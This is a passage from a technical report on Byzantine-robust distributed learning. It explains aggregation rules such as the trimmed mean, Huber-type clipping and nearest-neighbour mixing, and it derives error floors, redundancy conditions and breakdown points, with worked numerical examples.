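1. The rule averages the n − 2f values that it keeps, so its error is the sum of their deviations divided by n − 2f.
2. The honest deviations add up to zero, so subtracting all of them changes nothing. What remains is the deviations of the Byzantine values that the rule kept, at most f of them, minus those of the honest values that it dropped, at most 2f of them.
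3. If the rule kept q Byzantine values, it must have dropped at least q honest values at each end. Each surviving Byzantine value therefore lies between two dropped honest values and can't be further from the honest mean than both of them.
4. The squared deviations of the surviving Byzantine values therefore add up to no more than those of the dropped honest values, so all the terms in step 2 have squares adding up to at most twice the honest total. The square of a sum of 3f terms is at most 3f times the sum of their squares, which gives a squared error of at most 6f/(n − 2f)² times the honest total.

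The honest clients' total squared deviation from their mean is (n − f) times their variance, and substituting this gives the coefficient in the table. A vector's squared length is the sum of its squared coordinates, so the same κ works in any dimension. In earlier analyses of the coordinate-wise median, the coefficient grew with the dimension or the number of clients.

The dimension still matters because the permitted squared error grows with the total variance of the honest vectors. If they have a variance of 1 in each of d coordinates, their total variance is d. Gaucher and colleagues therefore discuss a stricter definition, which replaces the total variance with the largest variance in any single direction. This largest variance is 1 in the example if the coordinates are uncorrelated. Gaucher and colleagues cite a filtering algorithm that achieves a coefficient of order f/(n − 2f) under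 the stricter definition. None of the rules in the table has such a guarantee.

### A rule based on clipping

The Huber-type rule takes its name from an estimator that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. The server starts with a guess y of the honest mean and improves it in several passes over the same n vectors. In each pass it does the following:

1. It measures the distance from y to every vector and sets a threshold τ equal to the 2f-th largest distance.
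2. It takes the difference x_i − y for each client and shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped differences, divides by n − f, and moves y by the result.

A Byzantine vector can thus shift y by at most τ/(n − f) in one pass, no matter how far away it is. Write D for the squared distance from y to the honest mean and V for the variance of the honest vectors. Gaucher and colleagues show that after one more pass the squared distance is at most

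(2f/(n − f)) × (D + V).

With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the factor is ½. If D starts at 100 and V is 1, the bound falls to 50.5 after one pass, 25.75 after two and about 1.1 after ten. It settles at 1, which matches the κ of 1 in the table. In general, it settles at 2f/(n − 3f) times V if less than a third of the clients are Byzantine, which keeps the factor below 1. Above a third, this rule has no guarantee, while the other rules in the table have one up to a half.

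When few clients are Byzantine, this coefficient is about twice the lower bound for any rule, compared with six times for the trimmed mean. It stays below the trimmed mean's until roughly 31% of the clients are Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues know of no rule with a smaller proven coefficient.

The Huber-type rule also solves a problem that Karimireddy and colleagues had left open, because it computes its threshold from f and the vectors received. They recommended a similar method, centred clipping, but its guarantee requires a threshold that depends on the honest variance, which is unknown to the server.

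### Mixing the vectors first

Krum and the medians can also reach order f/n if the server prepares the vectors before applying them. In nearest-neighbour mixing, introduced by Allouah and colleagues, the server replaces every vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself. It then applies the rule to the n averages. If the rule alone has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

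(8f/(n − f)) × (κ + 1).

Mixing reduces the median's error in the example with 50 honest clients at −1, 50 at +1 and one attacker at +1. It replaces each vector with the average of its 100 nearest. For a client at +1, these are 51 vectors at +1 and 49 at −1, which average to 0.02. For a client at −1, they are 50 of each, which average to 0. The median is now 0.02 instead of 1, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.0004. In general, any group of n − f vectors differs from the honest group in at most f members, so averaging over it brings every honest client's vector close to the honest mean.

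The guarantee weakens as the fraction of Byzantine clients grows. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the formula gives 18 for Krum with mixing, which is worse than the 8 for Krum alone. Mixing improves the proven coefficients of Krum and the medians only when less than about a tenth of the clients are Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues list a related mixing step that replaces the 8 in the formula with a 4.

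Bucketing, an older mixing method from Karimireddy and colleagues, divides the vectors into random groups of size s, averages each group, and applies the aggregation rule to the averages. This divides the bound on the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, but it can also multiply the corrupted fraction by s, because one Byzantine vector corrupts the average of its whole group. They prove that, with a suitable s, the expected squared error is of order f/n for Krum if less than a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, and for the geometric median if less than half are.

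Averaging clients' values in random groups sometimes does not reduce their spread. Suppose four honest clients send −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the server averages them in random pairs. In one of the three possible pairings, equal values are grouped together, so the averages are −1 and 1, as spread out as before.

Karimireddy and colleagues' definition of robustness bounds the error only on average. It treats the inputs as random and assumes that the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ². The rule's expected squared error must then be at most cδρ², where δ is the corrupted fraction and c is a constant. A rule can meet this definition and still make a large error in some rounds, whereas (f,κ)-robustness bounds the error in every round.

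The older definition also measures spread by ρ², which depends on the most distant pair of honest clients, while the newer one uses the variance. If nine honest clients send 0 and one sends 10, the variance is 9 but ρ² is 100, so the older definition permits a larger error for the same c and δ. Allouah and colleagues show that every (f,κ)-robust rule satisfies the older definition with c = κn/(2f). This c stays constant as attackers become rarer only if κ shrinks in proportion to f/n. They argue that the worst case matters in training because Byzantine clients have their best chance to do damage in the rounds when random grouping fails.

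## The error floor for any training algorithm

The limit on κ applies to one round of aggregation, but training takes many rounds. A server might hope that its errors in different rounds cancel out, or that some algorithm other than robust gradient descent avoids them. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that neither hope holds in general. Their Theorem III assumes bounded gradient dissimilarity with constant G. For every training algorithm, there are honest clients with smooth, μ-strongly convex losses for which the output θ̂ has

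- an excess loss ℓ_H(θ̂) − min ℓ_H of order at least (f/n) × G²/μ, and
- a squared gradient length ‖∇ℓ_H(θ̂)‖² of order at least (f/n) × G².

"Of order at least" leaves out a constant factor that doesn't depend on f, n, G or μ. If the algorithm makes random choices, the bounds apply to the expected values. The theorem is about the worst case, so the same algorithm may do much better on other groups of clients.

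More computation does not lower this floor, because the proof already gives the algorithm every client's complete loss function.

The guarantee that Allouah and colleagues prove for robust gradient descent has the same feature. After T rounds with step size 1/L, the squared gradient length at the output is at most

4κG² + 4L(ℓ_H(θ_0) − inf ℓ_H)/T.

Suppose that κ = G = 1 and that L times the initial excess loss is 10. The bound is 4.4 after 100 rounds and 4.004 after 10,000, so running a hundred times as many rounds lowers it by less than a tenth. By Theorem III, no algorithm can eliminate the first term entirely, which an upper bound like this cannot establish on its own.

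### Deriving the floor with three groups of clients

The floor follows from a short calculation with quadratic losses. The version here uses three groups of clients, as Allouah and colleagues do in *Robust Distributed Learning*. They let the groups have different curvatures, which they need when B is positive. With B = 0, every client can have the same curvature μ:

- f clients have the loss ½μ‖θ − z‖², with its minimum at z;
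- n − 2f clients have the loss ½μ‖θ‖², with its minimum at 0;
- f more clients also have the loss ½μ‖θ‖².

Either the first f clients or the last f are Byzantine, and the server doesn't know which.

1. Suppose the last f clients are Byzantine. A fraction p = f/(n − f) of the honest clients then have their minimum at z and the rest have it at 0, so the honest loss has its minimum at pz.
2. Suppose instead that the first f clients are Byzantine. All honest clients now have their minimum at 0, and so does the honest loss.
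3. In the first scenario the honest gradients take two values, which differ by μz at every model. Their variance is p(1 − p)μ²‖z‖². In the second scenario it is zero. To put the two groups as far apart as the assumption allows, choose z so that p(1 − p)μ²‖z‖² = G².
4. The two minimisers are p‖z‖ apart. Any output is therefore at least p‖z‖/2 away from one of them, and its excess loss in that scenario is at least μp²‖z‖²/8.
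5. Substituting ‖z‖² = G²/(p(1 − p)μ²) turns this into (p/(1 − p)) × G²/(8μ). Since p/(1 − p) = f/(n − 2f), every (f,ε)-resilient algorithm has

ε ≥ G²f/(8μ(n − 2f)).

The gradient at a distance r from the minimum has length μr, so the same steps give a squared gradient length of at least G²f/(4(n − 2f)). Both bounds imply Theorem III, because f/(n − 2f) is larger than f/n.

With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and G = μ = 1, p is ¼ and ‖z‖² is 16/3, so the two unusual clients have their minimum about 2.31 away from everyone else's, which is at 0. The minimum of the honest loss is either at 0 or 0.577 away from it, toward the unusual clients' minimum. The safest output is halfway between these two points, at 0.289, where the excess loss is 1/24, or about 0.042, in both scenarios.

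The server could instead follow the majority and output 0. This would be exactly right if the two unusual clients were Byzantine, but if they were honest, the excess loss would be 1/6, four times as large.

The floor shrinks only in proportion to f/n because rarer attackers can pose as more unusual clients. If z were fixed, halving the number of attackers would roughly quarter the damage, since the minimisers are p‖z‖ apart and the excess loss grows with the square of that distance. But G limits only the average squared deviation, and a few extreme clients can produce the same variance as many mildly unusual ones. With one Byzantine client among 100, the condition in step 3 therefore allows z to be 10 away from everyone else's minimum, compared with 2.31 for two among ten. This increase in ‖z‖ cancels one of the two factors of p in the excess loss.

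The curvature μ is in the denominator because G limits how much gradients differ, and the same difference in gradients puts the minimisers farther apart on a flatter loss. If μ falls from 1 to 0.01 while G stays at 1, all distances grow a hundredfold and the floor rises from 0.042 to 4.2.

### A better constant

The earlier example with three clients at 0, 5 and 10 had G = 2.5 and an unavoidable excess loss of 3.125. The formula just derived gives a lower bound of only 0.78 for this example. Both bounds are valid, but the formula's is weaker because its second scenario has honest clients who agree perfectly, even though the assumption allows them a variance of G².

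To use that allowance, move the last f clients' minimum from 0 to −z. The honest loss now has its minimum at pz or at −pz, the honest variance is G² in both scenarios, and the minimisers are twice as far apart. The floor becomes four times as high:

ε ≥ G²f/(2μ(n − 2f)).

This gives 3.125 for the three clients, as expected, and 0.167 for the example with ten. The squared gradient length is now at least G²f/(n − 2f), which is G² times the smallest κ that any aggregation rule can have. In this sense, spreading the work over many rounds does not let the server beat the single-round limit.

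Papers in this field usually state the floor only up to a constant, so the factor of four doesn't affect their theorems, but it does change any value calculated from the formula.

### How the original proof differs

The proof in Karimireddy and colleagues' appendix also compares two scenarios, but in the first of them no client is Byzantine. All n clients are honest. Of these, f have the loss ½μθ² − G√(n/f)θ and the others have ½μθ², so the average loss has its minimum at G√(f/n)/μ. In the second scenario the f unusual clients are Byzantine and only pretend to have their losses, so the correct answer is 0. Half the distance between the two minimisers gives an excess loss of at least

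(f/n) × G²/(8μ).

Karimireddy and colleagues have a 4 where this formula has an 8 because their last step omits the factor ½ in the loss. This doesn't affect the order of the bound. Their bound on the squared gradient length, (f/n) × G²/4, is correct as printed.

The original proof assumes that the algorithm must tolerate any number of Byzantine clients up to f, including none. In the three-group version, exactly f clients are Byzantine in both scenarios, so the floor remains even if the server is given their exact number.

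The table compares the resulting floors on the excess loss for 100 clients with G = μ = 1.

| Byzantine clients | Original proof | Three groups, the last at 0 | Three groups, the last at −z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0051 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 25 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 49 | 0.061 | 3.1 | 12 |

When attackers are rare, the first two columns of floors nearly agree. Near one half they are very different. The original bound never rises above G²/(16μ) while attackers are a minority, so it gives no hint that anything special happens at f = n/2. The three-group bounds grow without limit there, in line with the ceiling of one half. (When B is positive, they grow without limit at a smaller corrupted fraction.)

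Karimireddy and colleagues call their theorem a "very strong negative result" and worry that it could be a major obstacle to deploying federated learning. How serious the obstacle is depends mostly on G, because the error floor scales with G².

### How many gradients it takes to approach the floor

Computation still determines how quickly training gets close to the floor. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) measure error by the expected length of the honest loss's gradient, without squaring it, and split it into Byzantine error and optimisation error. The Byzantine error is the smallest value that a method ever reaches, however long it runs. The optimisation error, written ε in this part of the report, is the rest, and it falls as the clients compute more gradients.

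Honest clients compute their gradients on random batches, and σ² bounds the variance of the resulting noise. In one query, every honest client computes one such gradient. The server combines the clients' vectors using an aggregation rule with robustness coefficient κ, which Shi and colleagues write as ρδ. It then updates the model using only the rule's outputs.

For strongly convex losses, they prove that the Byzantine error is of order at least √κ × G in the worst case. Reducing the optimisation error to ε takes a number of queries of order at least

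κσ²/ε² + σ²/((n − f)ε²) + √(L/μ) × log(μR/ε),

where R is the distance from the starting model to the best one. For smooth losses that need not be convex, the bound on the Byzantine error is the same, but the number of queries is of order at least

LΔ × (κσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + 1/ε²),

where Δ is the excess loss at the start.

The last term in both formulas is already known from training on a single machine without noise or attackers. The middle term comes from averaging out noise, work that the n − f honest clients share. Robust aggregation adds the first term, and having more clients doesn't reduce it if the corrupted fraction stays the same.

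Suppose ten clients, two of them Byzantine, train a strongly convex model with κ = 1, σ = 1 and a target of ε = 0.1. Up to constant factors, the first term is 100 and the middle term is 12.5. With 1,000 clients, 200 of them Byzantine, the middle term drops to 0.125 but the first is still 100. Halving ε multiplies both terms by four, or by sixteen for non-convex losses.

The proof of the first term for strongly convex losses uses clients that all have the same loss and differ only through noise. At the starting model the true gradient has length 2ε, so the model has to move. If each client sends the average of m noisy gradients, the variance among the honest vectors is about σ²/m, and a rule with coefficient κ may make a squared error of κσ²/m. As long as κσ²/m is at least (2ε)², the rule may return 0 and leave the model where it is. Moving the model therefore takes roughly κσ²/(4ε²) gradients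 per client, or 25 with the numbers above. Adding clients doesn't lower this number because the variance among their vectors stays the same.

For non-convex losses, Shi and colleagues use a function with a chain of about LΔ/ε² coordinates. An algorithm can discover these only one after another, and the gradient norm stays above ε until the algorithm reaches the last one. Each step along the chain takes on the order of κσ²/ε² queries, and multiplying this by the number of coordinates gives the first term.

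These bounds also indicate when further training stops being worthwhile. Once the optimisation error is as small as the Byzantine error, further training can at most halve the total error. Setting ε = √κ × G in the formula for strongly convex losses cancels κ and turns the first term into σ²/G². If the noise in a client's gradients is no larger than the differences between clients, this term adds only a few noisy gradients to the number the server needs to reach that point.

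Shi and colleagues found large gaps between their bounds and earlier guarantees for strongly convex losses. The algorithm that Data and Diggavi published in 2021 has a Byzantine error bound of order (L/μ)² × G, and its query bound contains the fifth power of L/μ. The one that Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui published in 2022 has an error bound of order G/(1 − 2f/n). Neither error bound shrinks to zero as attackers become rare. With one Byzantine client among 100 and L/μ = 10, these expressions give 100G and 1.02G, while √κ × G is about 0.1G for the smallest possible κ. Part of the gap comes from the aggregation rules, since Pillutla and colleagues use the geometric median, whose κ does not shrink with f/n.

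The gap was much smaller for non-convex losses. The algorithms of Karimireddy and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues already had a Byzantine error of the right order, and their query counts differed from the lower bound only by some additional terms. Shi and colleagues designed algorithms that close most of the remaining gaps, although some factors of L/μ are left for strongly convex losses.

### A hard aggregation rule in place of attackers

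The bound of order √κ × G differs from Theorem III in who chooses the aggregation rule, although it looks like Theorem III with f/n replaced by κ.

In Theorem III, the designer first chooses the whole algorithm, including how the server combines the clients' vectors. The adversary then chooses the clients' losses and which clients are Byzantine. In Lemma 4 of Shi and colleagues, the server receives only the aggregation rule's outputs, not the individual vectors, and the designer chooses only how to use those outputs. The adversary then chooses the losses and the rule itself, which may be any rule that meets the paper's robustness condition with coefficient κ.

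For ordinary gradients, the proof compares two problems in which all n clients are honest. Every client's gradient is larger by s = √κ × G in the second problem than in the first. The aggregation rule returns the honest mean plus s/2 in the first problem and the honest mean minus s/2 in the second, which are the same number. Its squared error is κG²/4 in both problems, which is within the permitted error because the honest variance here is more than G²/2. Since the server receives identical outputs, it trains the same model in both problems. The honest gradients at that model differ by s, so the gradient has a length of at least s/2 in at least one of the problems. The lemma also covers weighted combinations of past gradients.

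A server that saw the individual vectors could tell these two problems apart, since every client sends something different. If it also knew that nobody was Byzantine, it could take the plain mean and train without any lasting error. Lemma 4 therefore measures the error caused by relying on a poor summary of the clients' vectors. For κ = 4, a server that uses the worst such rule can be left with a gradient of length G, even if only one client in 100 might be Byzantine. In that case, the floor for algorithms with full access to the vectors is about 0.1G. If κ is of order f/n, both floors have the same order.

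The proof also has a technical weakness. It checks the rule's error only against the mean of all n clients, whereas (f,κ)-robustness requires the inequality for every group of n − f clients. In the example, n − f clients send identical vectors, so an (f,κ)-robust rule would have to return exactly that vector. A different example fixes this. Half of the honest gradients lie G above their mean and half lie G below it, so no group of n − f clients sends identical vectors. With ten clients, f = 2 and κ = 1, an (f,κ)-robust rule can still be wrong by about 0.7G, and the rest of the argument holds.

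The choice of rule affects the query bounds too. When all clients have identical data, the first term in Shi and colleagues' bound is still κσ²/ε². Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li studied that case in 2018, also assuming that the noisy gradients are bounded. Their algorithm examines each client's past gradients, which a server restricted to the rule's outputs can't do. Apart from a factor of L/μ and logarithms, its noise terms are (f/n)²σ²/ε² + σ²/(nε²). With 10,000 clients, 100 of them Byzantine, these add up to 0.0002σ²/ε², while κσ²/ε² is at least 0.01σ²/ε². An algorithm with access to the individual vectors can therefore need about fifty times fewer noisy gradients when L/μ is close to 1.

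## A condition on the minimisers instead of the gradients

The error floor of order (f/n) × G²/μ depends on a bound on how much honest gradients differ. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) assumes no such bound and instead compares the models that minimise the total losses of different groups of honest clients. If leaving out a few honest clients doesn't change the minimiser, the server can ignore them by mistake without harm.

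For a group A of clients, write M(A) for the set of models that minimise the sum of ℓ_i(θ) over i in A. The honest clients H have 2f-redundancy if

M(A) = M(H) for every group A of at least n − 2f honest clients.

The number n − 2f arises because even if the server picks n − f clients that look honest, up to f of them may still be Byzantine. It can therefore count on only n − 2f honest clients, and their losses must be enough to determine the answer. For example, if ten sensors locate an object and two may be faulty, any six accurate sensors must be enough to work out its position. Gupta and Vaidya point out that the same rule applies to error-correcting codes. A code of length n can repair any f wrong symbols only if every set of n − 2f correct symbols identifies the message.

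For convex, differentiable losses, they prove that a server can find the exact honest minimiser if and only if 2f-redundancy holds. This condition is demanding because it forces all honest clients to share a minimiser. Let θ\* minimise the honest loss, and take two groups of n − 2f honest clients that are identical except that one contains client i where the other contains client j. Both groups have a total gradient of zero at θ\*, so clients i and j must have the same gradient there. This holds for every pair, so all honest gradients at θ\* are equal. They also sum to zero, so each is zero.

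If the sensors have even small errors, each set of six gives a slightly different position and the condition fails. Liu and colleagues therefore relaxed it.

### Minimisers within a distance ε

The honest clients have (2f,ε)-redundancy if, for every group A of at least n − 2f of them, the Hausdorff distance between M(A) and M(H) is at most ε. This distance is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. When A and H each have a single minimiser, it is the ordinary distance between the two points. The redundancy gap is the smallest ε for which the clients have (2f,ε)-redundancy, and a gap of zero is called 2f-redundancy.

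(This version covers only the honest clients, as in Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*. Liu and colleagues impose the condition on every group of n − f clients, so Byzantine clients need a loss function too.)

Suppose there are three clients and one is Byzantine, so n − 2f = 1. The honest clients' losses are ½(θ + 1)² and ½(θ − 1)², which are minimised at −1 and 1, and the honest loss is minimised at 0. Each honest client's minimiser is at distance 1 from 0, so the redundancy gap is 1.

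In *Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2022) observe that every set of losses on a bounded region has some gap, which grows with f. They also let the server proceed without waiting for the r slowest clients, but the condition must then hold for even smaller groups, of n − r − 2f clients.

### Why no algorithm can beat the gap

Liu and colleagues prove that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee an output within ε of the honest minimiser only if (2f,ε)-redundancy holds. This holds even if the server knows every client's reported loss function in full. The proof uses losses with one parameter and a single minimiser for each group, which is enough to establish the limit in general:

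1. Suppose the gap is larger than ε. Then some group A of at least n − 2f honest clients has its minimiser θ_A more than ε away from the honest minimiser θ_H.
2. Add enough Byzantine clients to A to bring it up to n − f members. They report losses that put the enlarged group's minimiser at the mirror image of θ_H, equally far from θ_A on the other side. They can always do this by choosing losses whose gradients at that point cancel the total gradient of A.
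3. The server can't tell whether H or the enlarged group is the honest one, since both have n − f members.
4. The two correct answers are more than 2ε apart, so no output lies within ε of both.

In the three-client example, let A be the client at 1. The honest minimiser is at 0, and its mirror image on the other side of 1 is at 2. The Byzantine client reports ½(θ − 3)² because 1 and 3 average to 2. Any output is at least 1 away from either 0 or 2, and this distance is the redundancy gap. An output of 1 is exactly that far from both. As in the earlier two-scenario arguments, randomising the output doesn't help on average.

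The theorem allows an algorithm to do well on the clients at −1 and 1. A server that always output 0 would be exactly right for them, but it would be off by 2 if the honest clients were those at 1 and 3. An algorithm whose error is smaller than the gap on one honest group must have an error larger than the gap on its mirror image.

### Searching through groups of clients

In the other direction, Liu and colleagues prove that (2f,ε)-redundancy is enough for a guaranteed distance of 2ε. The losses need not be convex or differentiable, as long as every group of honest clients has a non-empty, closed set of minimisers. The algorithm is a search:

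1. Every client sends the server its complete loss function.
2. For each group T of n − f clients, the server finds a minimiser θ_T of the total loss. It measures how far θ_T is from the minimisers of each subgroup of n − 2f clients and records the largest of these distances as the group's score.
3. The server outputs θ_T for the group with the lowest score.

The honest group has a score of at most ε, so the winning group does too. The two groups share at least n − 2f clients. The winning group's minimiser θ_T is within ε of some minimiser of these shared clients, which is within ε of an honest minimiser. So θ_T is within 2ε of that honest minimiser.

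The search can miss by almost that much. Suppose the Byzantine client reports a minimum at 2.98 instead of 3. The honest pair has a score of 1, but the pair at 1 and 2.98 has its minimiser at 1.99 and a score of 0.99, so the server outputs 1.99 when the right answer is 0.

A simple change improves the result if each group has a single minimiser and the server knows ε. The server keeps the minimisers of all groups that score at most ε, one of which is the honest minimiser. Any two of these groups share at least n − 2f clients, so their minimisers are at most 2ε apart. With one parameter, the server can output the midpoint between the smallest and largest minimisers, which is within ε of them all and matches the lower limit. With more parameters, it can output the centre of the smallest ball that contains them, which is within √2 × ε of each by Jung's theorem. *A survey on secure decentralized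 optimization and learning* (2024) describes (2f,ε)-redundancy as necessary and sufficient for an error of ε, but the sufficiency theorem guarantees only 2ε.

Liu and colleagues say that the search takes too much computation to be very practical. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the server must minimise the total loss for each of 45 groups of eight clients and 210 groups of six. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 80. Minimising the loss for all of these would take about 17,000 years at a billion minimisations per second, and in machine learning a single minimisation is a whole training run. The server would also need each client's complete loss function, which in practice usually means having the client's data.

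Gupta and Vaidya describe a smaller search that needs no redundancy if all losses are non-negative. The server considers only groups of n − f clients and outputs a minimiser for the group with the lowest total loss. This group leaves out at most f honest clients, and the honest clients in it have a combined loss no larger than the minimum total loss of all honest clients. An honest client left out can have a higher loss than at the honest minimiser. If the Byzantine client copies the client at 1, for example, the server outputs 1, and the client at −1 has a loss of 2 instead of ½.

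### Cheaper methods based on gradients

Liu and colleagues also analyse gradient descent with two aggregation rules. In comparative gradient elimination, the server discards the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. Suppose each honest client's loss is L-smooth and the honest loss is μ-strongly convex. With suitably shrinking steps, the distance to the honest minimiser eventually falls to at most

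(4Lf/(αμ)) × ε, where α = 1 − (f/n)(1 + 2L/μ),

provided that α is positive. If L = μ and one client in ten is Byzantine, this is 5.7ε. With ten Byzantine clients among 100 it is 57ε, although the corrupted fraction is the same, because the formula contains f itself. If L/μ is 5, α is negative in both cases and there is no guarantee.

They tested the rule on a regression problem with two parameters and six clients, one of them Byzantine. The redundancy gap was 0.089. The final error was 0.024 when the Byzantine client reversed its gradient and less than 0.0001 when it sent random vectors. The constants they report give α ≈ −0.10, so their theorem doesn't cover this experiment, and the rule did better than the theorem guarantees. Both errors are below the gap, but they don't contradict the lower limit because neither attack was designed to imitate a mirror-image honest group.

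Their theorem for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean assumes that any two honest gradients differ by at most λ times the length of the longer one, where λ is less than μ/(L√d) and therefore less than 1. At a model that minimises one client's loss, that client's gradient is zero, so any other honest gradient differs from it by its own full length. This violates the assumption unless the other gradient is also zero. So if each honest client has a minimiser in the region where training takes place, all of them must share it, and the theorem covers only the case where exact recovery is the goal.

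### Comparison with gradient bounds

For the three clients at −1, 1 and 3, the two approaches agree. The honest gradients have variance 1, so G = 1, and μ is 1 as well. For quadratic losses, the floor on distance derived from G is (G/μ) × √(f/(n − 2f)), which is also 1.

The redundancy gap is a distance, so unlike G and the excess loss, it doesn't depend on the scale of the losses. This is an advantage when the parameters themselves matter, as when sensors locate an object. For a model used only for prediction, the loss may be more relevant. An output at distance 1 from the minimiser has an excess loss of 0.5 if the curvature is 1, but 0.005 if the curvature is 0.01.

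The gap is also specific to one set of loss functions, whereas a floor stated in terms of G is the worst case over all clients that satisfy the bound. Suppose n = 10, f = 2, and each of the eight honest clients has a loss of the form ½(θ − z)². The table shows two arrangements of their minimisers, both with G = 1.

| Minima of the honest clients | Honest minimiser | Minimiser after leaving out two clients (worst case) | Redundancy gap |
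|---|---|---|---|
| Four at −1, four at 1 | 0 | ±0.333 | 0.333 |
| Six at 0, two at 2.31 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.577 |

A theorem that uses only G must allow for the arrangement with two outliers, so its floor is 0.577 for both arrangements. The redundancy gap shows that the evenly split clients are easier to protect.

This precision is hard to use, because calculating the gap requires the honest clients' loss functions and a separate minimisation for every large enough group of them. Nobody could do this for a large neural network. G is also unknown to the server, but it fits more naturally into the analysis of gradient descent because it limits the differences between the vectors that honest clients send in each round.

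The redundancy gap sometimes also reveals a problem that G alone does not. The earlier least-squares clients with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have losses ½θ² and a constant ½. They satisfy the (G,B) condition with G = 0 and B = 1, and θ = 0 minimises both losses. Suppose a third client reports ½(θ − D)². If the first two clients are honest, the right answer is 0. If the client with the constant loss and the third client are honest, the right answer is D. Any output misses one of these by at least D/2, and D can be arbitrarily large, so no algorithm can guarantee a finite error even though only a third of the clients are Byzantine. The redundancy gap is infinite, because every model minimises the constant loss. A shared minimiser is therefore not enough for exact recovery, since the losses of every group of n − 2f honest clients must also determine it. Here n − 2f = 1, so the client with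 the constant loss is such a group by itself, and its loss does not determine the minimiser.

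## Why the tolerable corrupted fraction can fall below one half

In the least-squares example with a constant loss, one Byzantine client among three was enough to rule out every guarantee. Allouah and colleagues prove a general theorem in *Robust Distributed Learning* that covers this example. It assumes that 0 < f < n/2, that the honest loss is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex with μ < L, and that the honest clients satisfy the (G,B) condition with G > 0. An algorithm can then be (f,ε)-resilient, with ε again measuring excess loss, only if

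f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ G²f/(8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)).

The fraction 1/(2 + B²) is the breakdown point. When the corrupted fraction reaches it, no algorithm can guarantee any finite error for all clients that satisfy the assumptions. When B = 0, the theorem gives a breakdown point of one half and the floor derived earlier from three groups of clients. A larger B lowers the breakdown point and raises the floor at every corrupted fraction below it. The table shows this for f/n = 0.2.

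| B² | Breakdown point | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) | Floor on the excess loss for G = μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1/5 | Denominator is zero | No finite error possible |

The floor rises slowly at first and then very fast. It is 1.25 at B² = 2.9 and 12.5 at B² = 2.99.

When losses may not be convex, the usual goal is a small gradient instead of a small excess loss. The corresponding lower bound on the squared gradient length is G²f/(4(n − (2 + B²)f)). This bound follows from the same hard examples, because the squared gradient length of a μ-strongly convex loss is at least 2μ times its excess loss.

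Like the earlier floors, this is a statement about the worst case. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, put it carefully: some learning problem that satisfies the (G,B) condition has the breakdown point 1/(2 + B²). Other problems with the same G and B may tolerate more Byzantine clients. Gaucher and colleagues likewise call 1/(2 + B²) an upper bound on the breakdown point that an algorithm can achieve. (They restate the theorem with ≤ in place of <, but guarantees already fail when the two sides are equal.)

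*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* explains that, roughly, G measures how far apart the clients' minimisers are and B measures how much their gradients differ in scale. Differences in scale matter because clients with steep losses have more influence on where the honest loss is minimised. If a few steep clients determine the minimum and the other honest clients' losses are nearly flat, attackers need only match the number of steep clients.

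### Breakdown with constant losses

The argument is shortest in a limiting case, which simplifies the construction of Allouah and colleagues by making some of the losses completely flat. There are again three groups:

- f clients have the loss ½α‖θ − z‖², with its minimum at z;
- n − 2f clients have a constant loss;
- f more clients have the loss ½α‖θ‖², with its minimum at 0.

Either the first f clients or the last f are Byzantine. The server may have every client's complete loss function, but it is not told which of the two groups is honest.

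1. If the last f clients are Byzantine, the honest loss has its minimum at z, because constant losses have no effect on the minimiser. If the first f clients are Byzantine, the minimum is at 0.
2. In the first scenario, a fraction p = f/(n − f) of the honest clients send α(θ − z) and the rest send 0. The mean gradient is pα(θ − z), and the variance is p(1 − p)α²‖θ − z‖².
3. The variance divided by the squared length of the mean is (1 − p)/p, or (n − 2f)/f, at every model except z, where both are zero. The (G,B) condition therefore holds with G = 0 exactly when B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f. This rearranges to f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). The second scenario gives the same ratio.
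4. The ratio does not depend on z, so z can be as far from 0 as the adversary likes. Choosing α = μ(n − f)/f gives the honest loss a curvature of exactly μ. Any output is at least ‖z‖/2 away from one of the two minima, so its excess loss in that scenario is at least μ‖z‖²/8, which has no upper limit.

With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and μ = 1, the steep clients have α = 4. In the first scenario, six honest clients send 0 and two send 4(θ − z). Their mean is θ − z and their variance is 3(θ − z)², so the (G,B) condition holds with B² = 3 and G = 0 for every z. It does not hold with B² = 2 for any G, because 3(θ − z)² exceeds G² + 2(θ − z)² once θ is far enough from z. With three clients, one of them Byzantine, the ratio (n − 2f)/f is 1 and guarantees fail at a Byzantine fraction of one third, as in the least-squares example.

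Constant losses can arise in practice. Suppose ten hospitals train a linear model in which one parameter describes the effect of a rare drug. Six honest hospitals never prescribe the drug, so the corresponding input is always zero in their data and their losses do not depend on that parameter. Two other honest hospitals do prescribe it, and two Byzantine hospitals claim to. Eight of the ten hospitals are honest, but the server gets information about this parameter from only two of them, along with false information from the two Byzantine hospitals.

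With B = 0, the condition excludes this example because the variance grows without limit as θ moves away from z. The B² term allows that growth. Moving z farther away increases the variance and the squared mean gradient by the same factor, so the condition does not limit how far apart the two possible answers can be.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* describes the theorem as a limit on deterministic algorithms, but, as in the earlier two-scenario arguments, randomising the output would not help on average.

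### The construction with curved losses

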